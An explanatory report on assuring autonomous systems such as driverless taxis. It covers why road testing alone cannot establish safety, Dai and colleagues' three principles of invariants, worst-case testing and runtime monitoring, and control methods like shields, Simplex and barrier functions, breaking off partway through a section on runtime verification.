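# Design principles for assuring autonomous systems: invariants, adversarial testing and runtime monitoring

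## What does it mean to assure an autonomous system, and which three principles are proposed?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that senses, decides and acts without a person approving each action. Examples include driverless taxis, aircraft autopilots, warehouse robots, automated supply chains and software agents that place orders. Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence and argument, that such a system will behave acceptably in its intended use.

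*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots for hazardous sites, uses household examples to distinguish autonomous systems, which make decisions, from merely automatic ones. A thermostat is automatic because it only flips a switch at a set temperature. A robot vacuum cleaner that follows the same path every day is automatic too, but one that postpones the job because somebody in the house is asleep has made a decision. According to Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, people value autonomous systems for coping with situations that nobody programmed in advance, but the same ability makes their behaviour hard to vouch for. Dstl also distinguishes assurance, which comes in degrees, from a guarantee. A fleet of thousands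 that runs for years needs more assurance than a handful of machines on a short trial.

### The basic terms, on one driverless taxi

For example, the operator of a driverless taxi service in an American city first states an operational design domain, which is the set of places, weather, tasks and traffic in which the taxi has to work. The domain might be mapped city streets with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour and no snow or ice. The operator makes no claims about the taxi outside that domain.

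Engineers then look for hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, define a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. A school bus that has stopped to let children off is one example, because a child may step into the road from behind it. The engineers try to eliminate the hazard, perhaps by routing taxis away from school runs. If they can't, they mitigate it with a rule that the taxi must stop and wait. Mitigations bring new hazards. For example, a taxi that brakes hard for every large yellow vehicle will eventually be hit from behind.

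Assurance involves two kinds of checking, verification and validation. Dstl summarises verification as the question "did we build the thing right?" and validation as "did we build the right thing?" For the taxi, verification means checking that the software obeys the rule "stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing". Validation means checking that obeying the rule would keep the children safe, which it might not if the bus has a broken light. Bloomfield and Rushby add that verification could in principle be perfect, because it compares one description with another, while validation rests on assumptions about the outside world. They regard getting those assumptions right as often the most error-prone part of the job. Engineers set out the resulting claims and evidence in a structured argument called an assurance case.

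All this works well for conventional machinery because engineers can understand it almost completely. But if a taxi recognises buses with a neural network, the network has learned to do so from examples, and nobody can tell from its millions of numerical weights why it recognises one bus and misses another. The obvious approach is therefore to put the taxi on the road and count what goes wrong.

### Why driving more miles does not settle the matter

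Suppose that a system has run for n hours without a failure and that an assessor knows nothing else about it. Bloomfield and Rushby give roughly even odds that it will run for another n. The rule comes from Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate λ, so the chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). An assessor who begins by treating every value of λ as equally plausible, and then sees t₀ clean hours, should give more weight to the low rates. Averaging over the rates that remain plausible gives

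P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half. After 1,000 hours without a failure, we can have 91% confidence in the next 100 hours, 50% in the next 1,000, and only about 9% in the next 10,000.

Regulators require catastrophic failures in airliners to be so unlikely that none is expected in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. Bloomfield and Rushby put that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about ninety minutes each, so the requirement amounts to no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. To establish even odds that a system meets that target by testing alone, a manufacturer would have to run it for a billion hours, or around 115,000 years. With a thousand copies running day and night, the test would still take more than a century.

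Human drivers set a low bar for cars, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept a driverless car that was only somewhat better. They quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, as saying that even a tenfold improvement would be nowhere near enough. If the target is a hundred times better than human drivers, at city speeds it is within a factor of three of the airliner's target.

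Even odds is also a weak standard, and assessors more often want 95% confidence. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for a small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n. Zero failures in n trials thus puts a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. For the airliner, this means three billion hours. The 95% describes how severe the test was, not the probability that the system is safe. As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, if the true rate were above the bound, a clean run of that length would occur at most 5% of the time.

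In *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. American drivers at the time caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that they are no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles and some 400 years, if the rate were about the same as for human drivers. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) halves the permitted death rate and adds a safety factor of two, which raises the requirement to 844 million miles without a death.

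In 2016 these distances were out of reach, since Google's test fleet had covered only 1.3 million miles, but they are closer now. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, reported that Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) summarised an independent study of about 50 million of these miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

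This is ample evidence about ordinary crashes and injuries, but not about deaths. Human drivers injure someone often enough (77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in RAND's figures) that about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the taxis match them. Even with no deaths, a record of 271 million miles would only just begin to show that the taxis are no more lethal than the average driver. Showing that they are a hundred times safer would take about 27 billion miles without a death.

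The calculation also assumes a single, unchanging taxi. In December 2025 a US regulator disclosed that Waymo had recalled its vehicles over a software fault that could make them pass stopped school buses. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) open their case for stricter design in *Assured Autonomy* with this episode. Fixing such a fault requires new software, which is, strictly speaking, a new system. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) takes the strict position that the mileage count returns to zero after any code change, because the change may have introduced a failure that the old version did not have. Littlewood and Strigini had made much the same point about repairs, arguing that there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do.

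That is probably too strict for everyday use. Zhao and colleagues accept a constant failure rate as a first approximation where, for instance, a simple, unchanging safety subsystem catches most of the learned software's mistakes. But someone then has to argue that these conditions hold, and that argument is not about mileage. Moving to a new city raises the same difficulty, because a failure rate applies only to a system in a particular environment.

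Fixing faults as they appear also doesn't help much. Littlewood and Strigini looked at test data from a command and control system whose developers repaired it after each failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total running time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Developers find and fix the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In one set of large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Simulated driving is far cheaper than real driving, and developers do billions of miles of it, but those miles are evidence of safety only to the extent that the simulator behaves like real streets.

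### What a strong prior is worth

Airliners are certified, and their safety record suggests that the certifiers are mostly right. Certifiers can do this because they start with some prior knowledge. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much such knowledge helps using conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a limited prior belief and then assumes the least favourable situation consistent with it.

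Return to RAND's target of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and call it p. Suppose that design evidence has already made an assessor 90% confident that the car is at least a hundred times safer than p. That is odds of nine to one before the first road mile. Confidence of 95% means nineteen to one, so the road test has only to double the odds, more or less. In the least favourable case the car is either exactly a hundred times safer than the target or a hair worse than it, and the number of clean miles needed to tell the two apart well enough is

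n = ln(19/9) / (p − p/100) ≈ 69 million,

a quarter of RAND's 275 million. If the assessor starts at 50%, the same formula gives about 273 million and the saving has all but gone.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar gain for conventional systems. An assessor who is 95% sure that a system contains no dangerous faults, and then sees it run for n hours without failure, can expect about 10n more. They combine this with a staged release. A new system with few copies in service might need to survive only 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing would be enough. Each year of service without failure then supports confidence in the next.

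The weak point is the source of the 90% or 95% confidence, which for conventional software comes from understanding the design. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for the discount, because that understanding is missing. Anyone who wants to release such a system needs another source of confidence, and the three principles can be read as proposals for where to find it.

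### The three principles

Dai and colleagues work in operations research, the mathematical study of planning and allocation under constraints. Their paper, first circulated in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, is about companies that let generative models place orders, route vehicles or schedule hospital beds. These models produce new text, plans or scenarios by imitating patterns in data.

Dai and colleagues start from what they call the autonomy paradox, that "greater autonomy demands more structure". They argue that a more capable system needs more rules, not fewer, because autonomy brings speed and scale, which multiply the harm from small errors and rare failures. A planner who signs off every order applies many rules that are not written down. Without the planner, somebody has to write those rules down and enforce them, so the point is less paradoxical than the name suggests. Dai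 and colleagues see the job of their own field changing as autonomy grows, from solving a given problem for a human decision-maker, to checking a model's suggestions, to designing the whole set of rules under which the machines operate.

Dai and colleagues define assurance more narrowly than Dstl does, as a property of the system in use, where each action changes the situation in which the system must act next. They list five parts without defining each one, but for the taxi they would mean roughly the following. Feasibility means that every manoeuvre stays within the hard limits, so the taxi does not pass the stopped bus or plan a stop that its brakes cannot make. Robustness to shift means that the taxi still copes when conditions differ from its training, such as in heavy rain or with an unfamiliar model of bus. Detectability means that the operator can tell when performance has gone wrong,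 and recoverability means that the taxi then has a way back to safety. Auditability means that an investigator can later reconstruct what the taxi did and why. Dai and colleagues say that nobody should extend a system's autonomy until each of the five has a measurable signal, a response fixed in advance, and a named owner who takes over when the signal goes bad.

To get there they propose three design choices, each against a different kind of failure.

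One principle is to build invariants into the system. An invariant is a property that must hold at every moment of operation, whatever else the system does. This is meant to prevent actions that look plausible but break a rule. For example, a model trained to imitate good driving produces likely manoeuvres, but some of these may still cut past a school bus. Dai and colleagues think that instructions, penalties in training and filters applied afterwards are too brittle to prevent this, and they want the component that proposes actions to respect the limits by construction.

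A system can obey all its rules and still do badly when several things go wrong together. Such combinations are rare, so they barely affect average performance. The second principle is therefore to search for the worst case during development. The designers use an adversary, usually an algorithm, to look for the conditions in which this particular system performs worst, and then improve how the system handles them. For the taxi, those conditions might be low sun behind the bus, a dirty camera and a child running, all at once.

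The third principle deals with conditions changing from those the designers planned for. A monitor watches the running system and raises an alarm when it detects a stated condition. Escalation then hands the decision to a more cautious mode or to a person, and a fallback, such as pulling over, maintains safety in the meantime. Dai and colleagues insist that engineers design this response beforehand, including its triggers and who or what has the authority to act, so that no one has to improvise when an alarm is raised.

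They acknowledge that each principle is paired with the failure it mainly addresses, but can help with others. For example, a monitor will also catch some broken rules. They hold that none of the three principles is enough on its own.

Dai and colleagues call their article "conceptual and design-oriented", and they report no experiment of their own. Their fullest worked example, a factory supplying a distribution centre, consists of equations without data. The experimental result they rely on most comes from other researchers' laboratory study from late 2025, in which groups of AI agents ran the Beer Game, a classroom exercise in supply-chain management, at lower cost than human teams. Dai and colleagues themselves conclude that these gains depended heavily on the rules around the agents. The paper is therefore best read as a clear statement of a design philosophy, and evidence that the philosophy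 works has to come from the fields where engineers have tried its parts.

The three principles draw on old ideas. Railway engineers devised signalling rules to keep two trains from using the same track, and later enforced such rules with interlocks. These rules were invariants, though the engineers didn't call them that. Control engineering goes back to the mechanical governor. Nuclear plants have emergency shutdown systems that act only when another system has let the plant drift towards danger. Worst-case search comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's game theory of 1944, through the robust optimisation of the 1990s, and power-grid operators practise a version of it when they plan for the loss of one major component and then a second. Statistical monitoring with calibrated alarms dates from Walter Shewhart's work on factory quality control, published in 1931. Civil aviation's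 certification rules combine elements of all three principles. The title had also been used before, in *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020), which reported on a series of workshops about the same problem.

Those workshops also found that assurance is "context-dependent and not once-and-for-all". The three principles are most vulnerable on this point, because each rests on something that engineers settled before release. The taxi's rule about stopping distance assumes a certain grip between tyre and road. The worst-case search covered the kinds of bus that existed in the simulator. Engineers chose the alarm thresholds from the first year's data. Tyres wear, the school district buys new buses and the software changes, but the proofs and test reports stay the same. This leaves open how anyone would know that a principle that held at release has since stopped holding.

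## What is an invariant, and how is it built into a system with learned components?

An invariant is a rule the system must never break, such as "the taxi never touches the vehicle in front". To build it in, engineers need a test that a computer can apply before each action. The test must work even though nobody can predict what a learned planner will propose, and it must do more than check whether the action breaks the rule immediately.

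### Obeying a rule now, and being able to go on obeying it

The standard definitions appear in a tutorial, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. They describe a system by its state x, a list of numbers such as position and speed. Each safety rule becomes a function φᵢ(x) that is zero or positive as long as the system obeys the rule. The constraint set contains every state in which the system is breaking no rule at that moment:

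C_A = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every rule i}.

Suppose two aircraft fly in formation at the same height and must stay at least 30 metres apart. Then φ is the distance between them in metres, minus 30. A wingman 31 metres from the leader is in the constraint set, but if he is closing fast, he may already be unable to turn away in time.

A useful test therefore has to include the future. A set of states C_S inside the constraint set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves:

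x(t₀) ∈ C_S implies x(t) ∈ C_S for all t ≥ t₀.

Whether a system stays inside a set depends on its controller. Hobbs and colleagues call a set control invariant if at least one controller can keep the system inside it, within the physical limits of the brakes, engines and so on. The largest such set is the full safe set, which mathematicians call the viability kernel. Outside it, no controller can prevent an eventual violation. Engineers often use a smaller set because they can't calculate the full one.

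### A car and a wall

Suppose that a car is driving straight at a wall. Its state is its distance d from the wall and its speed v, and the rule is that d must not fall below zero. The brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². A car that brakes at this rate needs v²/(2·5) metres to stop, so the safe set is

d ≥ v²/10.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 42 metres from the wall, the car needs 40 metres to stop. A learned planner outputs a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² for the next tenth of a second. In that time the car would cover 2.01 metres and reach 20.2 m/s. It would then be 39.99 metres from the wall and need 20.2²/10 = 40.80 metres to stop, so the test blocks the acceleration.

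If the car brakes fully instead, it covers 1.975 metres and slows to 19.5 m/s. It is then 40.025 metres from the wall and needs 38.025 metres to stop, so it still has 2 metres to spare. This margin stays the same after every further tenth of a second, because braking shortens the stopping distance exactly as fast as the car approaches the wall. Full braking therefore makes the set forward invariant, which proves that it is also control invariant.

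A test that checked only the car's current state would have allowed the acceleration, since a car 39.99 metres from a wall is not breaking any rule. Even if the car then braked as hard as it could, it would hit the wall about three and a half seconds later at nearly 3 m/s, having obeyed the rule until impact.

### Removing unsafe actions from the list

One way to enforce the safe set is to remove unsafe actions before the planner chooses. Suppose the actions are full braking, gentle braking at 2 m/s², coasting, and accelerating at 2 m/s². At 20 m/s and 42 metres from the wall, only accelerating would take the car out of the safe set, so the planner may choose any of the other three. If it coasts, the car will be exactly 40 metres from the wall and still doing 20 m/s, and full braking will be the only action left. Permission rules that withhold a tool from a software agent work similarly.

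The car has a simple formula for its safe set, but most systems don't. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. They find the safe set by treating the problem as a game in which the system picks actions and the environment responds in any way that a simplified model of the world allows. An algorithm starts with all the states that obey the rules and deletes each one from which the environment could force a violation, whichever action the system picks. Some of the remaining states may have depended on the deleted ones, so the algorithm repeats the process until there is nothing left to delete. The filter, which they call a shield, then permits only actions that are certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

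Their worked example is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the inlet valve is open, and out at 0 to 1 litre a second. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield computed from it uses two thresholds that nobody wrote into the rules. It forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres before the valve can close again. When the level is low, it opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

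The shield can also be placed after the learner, where it passes safe actions and replaces unsafe ones. This works even when the learner is a finished program with no information about the shield. During training, however, the designer must decide how to score an action that the shield replaced. The learner can receive either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. With the second option, it may never learn to avoid the unsafe action, since it isn't penalized for proposing it. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay in place after training with either option.

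They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, that action could end in a violation whatever the learner did next. But this means it blocks an action with a one-in-a-million chance of ending badly just as it blocks one that usually ends badly. Some newer work therefore bounds the probability of a violation instead of ruling violations out. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) does this for Markov decision processes, models in which each action leads to the next state with a stated probability. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the shield from a model that is itself learned.

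The proofs hold only in environments that fit the model. In the game that Alshiekh and colleagues use, the system wins automatically if the environment does something the model rules out. If the inlet delivers 3 litres a second, which the model rules out, the tank can overflow without contradicting the theorem.

### Keeping a simple controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture began as a way to install new control software while a machine is running. Seto, Krogh and colleagues demonstrated it in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (1998) on equipment that deposits thin films in semiconductor manufacturing. Crenshaw's doctoral dissertation (2008) traces the general version to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha, who combined a high-performance controller with a high-assurance one to give the system the features of the first and the safety of the second. Foo summarises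 Sha's argument in slides titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A simple core that can perform the critical functions makes a system reliable, while adding several different versions of the software may or may not help.

Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs (2022), in *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation*, write the switching rule in two lines:

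- if the primary controller's action leads to a predicted next state inside C_S, carry it out;
- otherwise, carry out the backup controller's action.

The car's backup controller applies full braking. The test is the same as before, but the planner cannot propose a second action. When it outputs 2 m/s² of acceleration, the backup controller replaces that with 5 m/s² of braking, although coasting would also have been safe.

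Simplex can also work without a formula for the safe set. The computer simulates taking the planner's action and then switching immediately to the backup. If the simulated path satisfies every rule and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill, the action is allowed. Hobbs and colleagues call this the implicit approach. It works better for complicated machines and changing surroundings, but a long simulated path is more sensitive to noise and errors in the model.

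The F-16 fighter has a system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. It continually predicts the path of one fixed manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, and performs the manoeuvre when that path comes too close to the terrain. The primary controller here is the pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. To avoid annoying conscious pilots, the designers measured how late pilots would pull up on their own and decided that the system should act only with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

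The Simplex argument doesn't depend on how the primary controller works, so that controller can be a neural network. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the safety proof when they change it. This partly answers the strict view that every software update resets the mileage count to zero, because the proof about collisions with the wall still holds after an update to the planner. The backup doesn't have to be fully verified either. In the implicit version, the backup only proposes escape routes, and if it fails to find a new one, the system can follow the last route that passed the check.

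However, the test is independent only of the component that proposes actions. It still depends on d and v, and if a neural network estimates the distance from camera images, any error in that estimate carries over into the test. The same is true of conventional sensors. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a failed navigation unit that could make the F-16's system roll upside down and pull towards the ground. The designers therefore required the system to stay inactive whenever a subsystem it relies on has failed. Similarly, a taxi can't enforce an invariant about its distance to a stopped school bus if it hasn't detected the bus.

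### Correcting the action by just enough

Control barrier functions change the proposed action only as much as safety requires, instead of switching abruptly between two controllers. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) starts from a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. For the car, h is the margin d − v²/10.

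A classical result, Nagumo's theorem, states that the system stays in the set if h is not decreasing whenever the system is on the boundary. This is awkward as an engineering rule, because the filter would do nothing until the last instant and then have to act at once. Requiring h never to decrease anywhere would be too strict, since the car could then never approach the wall at all. Ames and colleagues use a condition in between. In its simplest form it is

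dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it gets smaller. It follows that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so a margin that starts positive never reaches zero.

For the car, d falls at the rate v and the speed changes at the rate a, the acceleration. This gives dh/dt = −v(1 + a/5), and the condition becomes a limit on the acceleration:

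a ≤ 5(γh/v − 1).

At 20 m/s with a 2-metre margin, setting γ to 1 per second limits acceleration to −4.5 m/s², so the car has to brake almost fully. If γ is 10 per second, the limit is zero and the car may coast. A smaller γ also makes the filter act earlier. At 20 m/s, the filter allows a request to accelerate at 2 m/s² until the car is 68 metres from the wall if γ is 1, and until it is 42.8 metres away if γ is 10.

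At each step the computer then solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (a − a_planner)² subject to a ≤ 5(γh/v − 1) and a ≥ −5.

With one control, the solution is the planner's value, or the limit if the planner's value exceeds it. With several controls, such as steering and braking together, the problem is a quadratic program, a standard type that computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues report that related controllers have run 200 to 1,000 times a second on a walking robot and on model cars. They also add a performance goal, such as reaching the driver's chosen cruising speed, as a soft constraint, which the optimiser may violate with a penalty as long as it still meets the safety constraint. They tried the method in simulation on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

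Software can do much of the remaining work. Ravaioli and colleagues published a toolkit that calculates the derivatives once an engineer supplies the safety constraints, control limits and equations of motion.

Finding a valid h is the hard part. If an engineer used the plain distance d instead of the margin, its rate of change would be −v, which doesn't contain the acceleration, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Ames and colleagues show how to construct a suitable function in such cases if the controls are unlimited, but leave limited controls as an open question. Ten years later, *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) still describes constructing barrier functions for nonlinear systems with limited controls as an open problem.

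Those limits also affect what happens after a disturbance. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studied how the guarantee holds up when the real system departs from its model. In principle, the inequality pulls a system that has left the safe set back toward it, because it requires h to increase when h is negative. This doesn't help the car, because with a negative margin the formula calls for braking harder than 5 m/s², which the brakes can't do.

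A filter can also keep a system safe while preventing it from completing its task. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) reports that the filter can create unwanted resting points, to which the system returns after a small push. For example, a robot might stop in front of a pillar because its goal is directly behind the pillar. Later studies, cited in *Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026), report that the system can also enter endless loops or follow trajectories that grow without limit. None of these outcomes breaks the safety rule, because the rule doesn't require the system to reach its goal.

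### What the methods cost

Jäger and colleagues compare the main methods before presenting their own Simplex design, so they dwell on the weaknesses of the alternatives. Besides Simplex and barrier filters, they consider blending, which mixes the commands of the primary and backup controllers in changing proportions, and online reachability, which calculates at every step all the states the system could reach in the near future. The table combines their assessment with that of Hobbs and colleagues.

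| Method | Guarantee | Conservatism | Computing during operation | Chattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter | Strong, if h is valid and the optimiser finds an answer in time | Acts somewhat before the boundary | One optimisation per step; hard to time if the equations are awkward | Disputed |
| Blending | Hard to prove, because two commands can cancel out | May bring in the backup too early | Adjustable | Low by design |
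| Online reachability | A new proof at each step | Errors in the bounds add up and cause early takeovers | High | Not compared |
| Simplex with a precomputed safe set | Strong, if the backup can recover from every state in the set | Depends on how much of the true safe set the engineers could certify | Very low | Likely at the boundary, unless the switch has a delay or margin |

Blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. If one controller steers left around a tree and the other steers right, the average of their commands steers straight into it.

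The sources disagree about chattering, rapid switching that wears out machinery and jolts passengers. Hobbs and colleagues associate it with Simplex and describe barrier filters as smooth. Jäger and colleagues say barrier filters chatter too, because small fluctuations near the boundary turn the constraint on and off. Both can be right, because the filter's output can be steep even when it varies continuously, as Ames and colleagues proved it does under certain conditions. At 20 m/s, an error of 1 metre in the measured distance changes the car's permitted acceleration by 0.25 m/s² if γ is 1, and by 2.5 m/s² if γ is 10. A much smaller error can switch the Simplex car from accelerating at 2 m/s² to braking at 5 m/s². The usual remedy for Simplex is to hand control back only when the system is well inside the safe set.

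Jäger and colleagues built a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 metre of its path, and gave it two versions of a simple path-following program as backups. Certifying the safe region for one version took about 100 minutes on a laptop, even though the state had only two numbers, the sideways error and the heading error. Afterwards, the checks took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, which had a control period of 50 milliseconds.

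In the first tests, the simulator used the same equations as the proof. The researchers reversed the primary controller's steering for three seconds in each run. A check that looked one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough, and the largest deviation in 4,000 runs was 0.98 metres. They then used a simulator with wheel slip and noisy sensors, where the same check let the robot stray by up to 3.3 metres. On the real robot, the check failed in every configuration, once by more than 11 metres. Looking ten steps ahead removed most of the violations, and looking fifteen ahead removed all of them.

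The mathematics was correct, but the equations left out the wheel slip and delays of a real machine. The researchers found the longer look-ahead by trial and hope to replace it with a proved margin. The evidence for it is also thin. With the fifteen-step setting, the backup took control 70 times without a violation. By the 3/n rule, this puts a 95% upper bound of about 4% on the failure rate per takeover, if the takeovers were independent. The team then let a neural network trained on human driving steer the robot around an urban track, with a twelve-step look-ahead. In three runs, the robot needed about one brief intervention per run and never strayed more than 0.42 metres from the path.

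### Building the rule into a generative model

The methods so far test or correct one action at a time, but a generative model may produce a whole week's delivery schedule at once. Dai and colleagues distinguish two sorts of requirement on such output. Semantic constraints concern qualities such as its style, its labels or whose preferences it suits, and a schedule that breaks one is worse but can still be carried out. Structural constraints are the conditions a plan must meet to be carried out at all, such as that no van exceeds its capacity and no warehouse ships goods it doesn't have.

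They argue that much research on constraining generative models deals with semantic constraints, and that success there is little evidence of success with vans and warehouses. The distinction is useful but less sharp than it looks. Dai and colleagues list fairness criteria as semantic, but later remark that fairness requirements in hiring and credit are increasingly becoming mathematical constraints. The practical test is whether someone has written the requirement as a formula that a computer can check.

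Suppose a warehouse holds 100 pallets, and a model proposes sending 50, 36 and 20 to three shops, a total of 106. Instructions and training penalties can't rule this out. Projection is more reliable. It replaces the proposal with the nearest plan that totals no more than 100, here 48, 34 and 18. The barrier filter uses the same idea. Dai and colleagues accept projection where necessary, but object to relying on it, because the model then only proposes plans and a separate system has to enforce the rule. They would prefer a generator that can't produce a plan that exceeds the stock.

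For this they recommend flow-based models. Such a model starts from a random point X₀ and moves it along a path given by

dX_t/dt = v(X_t, t),

where v is a velocity that the model has learned and t is time within the generating process. The end of the path is the output. All the randomness is in the starting point. If the three shipments start at a total of 100, and the designer forces the three velocities always to add up to zero, the total is 100 at the end as well. For a limit such as a van's capacity, the velocity at the limit must not point outwards, which is Nagumo's condition again.

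Diffusion models, which produce most AI-generated images, begin with noise and remove it in many small steps. Unlike flow models, they usually add fresh randomness as they go. Designers can steer or project the result at each step, but Dai and colleagues consider it harder to certify each output and trace how it came about. With a flow model, an investigator who has the starting point and the same solver can reproduce a bad plan exactly.

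Traceability is the stronger of their two arguments. The other is that a generator should satisfy the rules all along its path, but here they conflate the sequence of events in the output with the sequence of drafts that leads to it. A delivery schedule has to be feasible on every day of the week, but a diffusion model generates the whole week as a single object and refines it over many drafts. Any number of the intermediate drafts can be infeasible without harm because nobody acts on them, provided that a reliable check is applied to the final schedule before the warehouse uses it.

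Feasibility by construction also has conditions. The starting point must already obey the rule, which ordinary random noise doesn't. A computer follows the path in finite steps, so it can overshoot a curved boundary even when the velocity is correct. A continuous path also produces fractional quantities, such as 33.4 pallets, so for problems that require whole numbers, Dai and colleagues add a conventional optimiser that repairs the plan at the end. They suggest logging each repair and treating frequent repairs as a warning sign. This is sensible, but the repair step brings back the filter that the design was meant to avoid.

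One of their formulations is also weaker than an invariant, because it only requires generated scenarios to be feasible with probability at least 1 − ε. If ε is 0.001, a company that generates 10,000 scenarios a day could expect up to ten of them to be infeasible.

Dai and colleagues concede much of this. They present flow models as a design pattern without claiming better performance. They note that diffusion models can also run deterministically, and that a language model set to give reproducible answers may still give infeasible ones. They write that determinism doesn't guarantee safety and "can also scale misspecification faster if invariants are wrong". In the car example, if a fleet's software assumes brakes that deliver 5 m/s² but a wet road allows only 3 m/s², every car calculates the same wrong safe set.

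## How can one check that an invariant still holds in deployment?

A proof that a car will not hit a wall remains mathematically valid whatever happens on the road, but it stops applying to the car if its assumptions fail, even when the software is unchanged. The car's safe set was calculated for brakes that slow it by 5 m/s². If rain cuts this to 4 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 20²/(2·4) = 50 metres to stop, while its software still uses 40 metres. Starting from 42 metres, where the dry-road calculation left 2 metres to spare, a car that brakes as hard as it can now hits the wall at 8 m/s.

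### Where a correct proof can fail

On the wet road, the world differs from the model. The delivery robot that Jäger and colleagues built had the same problem, because the equations in the proof left out wheel slip.

A program can also behave differently from what the engineers assumed in their proof. Suppose the proof assumes a decision every tenth of a second, but under heavy load the computer sometimes takes three tenths. At 20 m/s the car travels 4 metres during the extra delay, which is twice its margin. Rounding errors, mixed-up units and a filter accidentally left off after a test have similar effects.

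Finally, a rule as written may not express what people wanted. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues (2022) point out that legislators wrote traffic rules for people, who interpret them in context. The British Highway Code tells an overtaking driver to move back to the left as soon as possible without cutting in. An engineer who turns this into a formula has to choose a distance, and if the choice is poor, the car will drive badly even when it satisfies the formula. The Code also asks drivers not to pull out if doing so would make somebody else slow down. To check this, the software has to make assumptions about what the other driver will do, and Abeywickrama and colleagues warn that if those assumptions fail, the safety of the whole system is in question.

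Detecting each of these failures requires different evidence. Timing tests will show that a computer is slow but not that a road is wet, and no measurement of the car will show that its designers chose the wrong rule.

### Comparing the rule with the record

Runtime verification checks a running system against a rule written in formal logic. Engineers usually write the rule in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. For example, "the taxi never passes a school bus while the bus's stop arm is out" becomes

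always (arm out → not passing).

A compiler turns this formula into a monitor, a small machine with a few internal states. Each event the taxi sends moves the monitor from one state to another, so it doesn't need to store the whole journey. After every event, the monitor gives one of three verdicts: "false" if the rule is broken and no future event could repair it, "true" if no future event could break it, and "not yet known" otherwise.

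The rule "the taxi stays still until the arm folds in" applies from the moment the taxi stops for a bus. While the arm is out and the taxi is still, the verdict is "not yet known". It becomes "true" if the arm folds in, or "false" if the taxi rolls forward first. Either verdict is final for that stop.

Many rules can never get both answers, however long the record.

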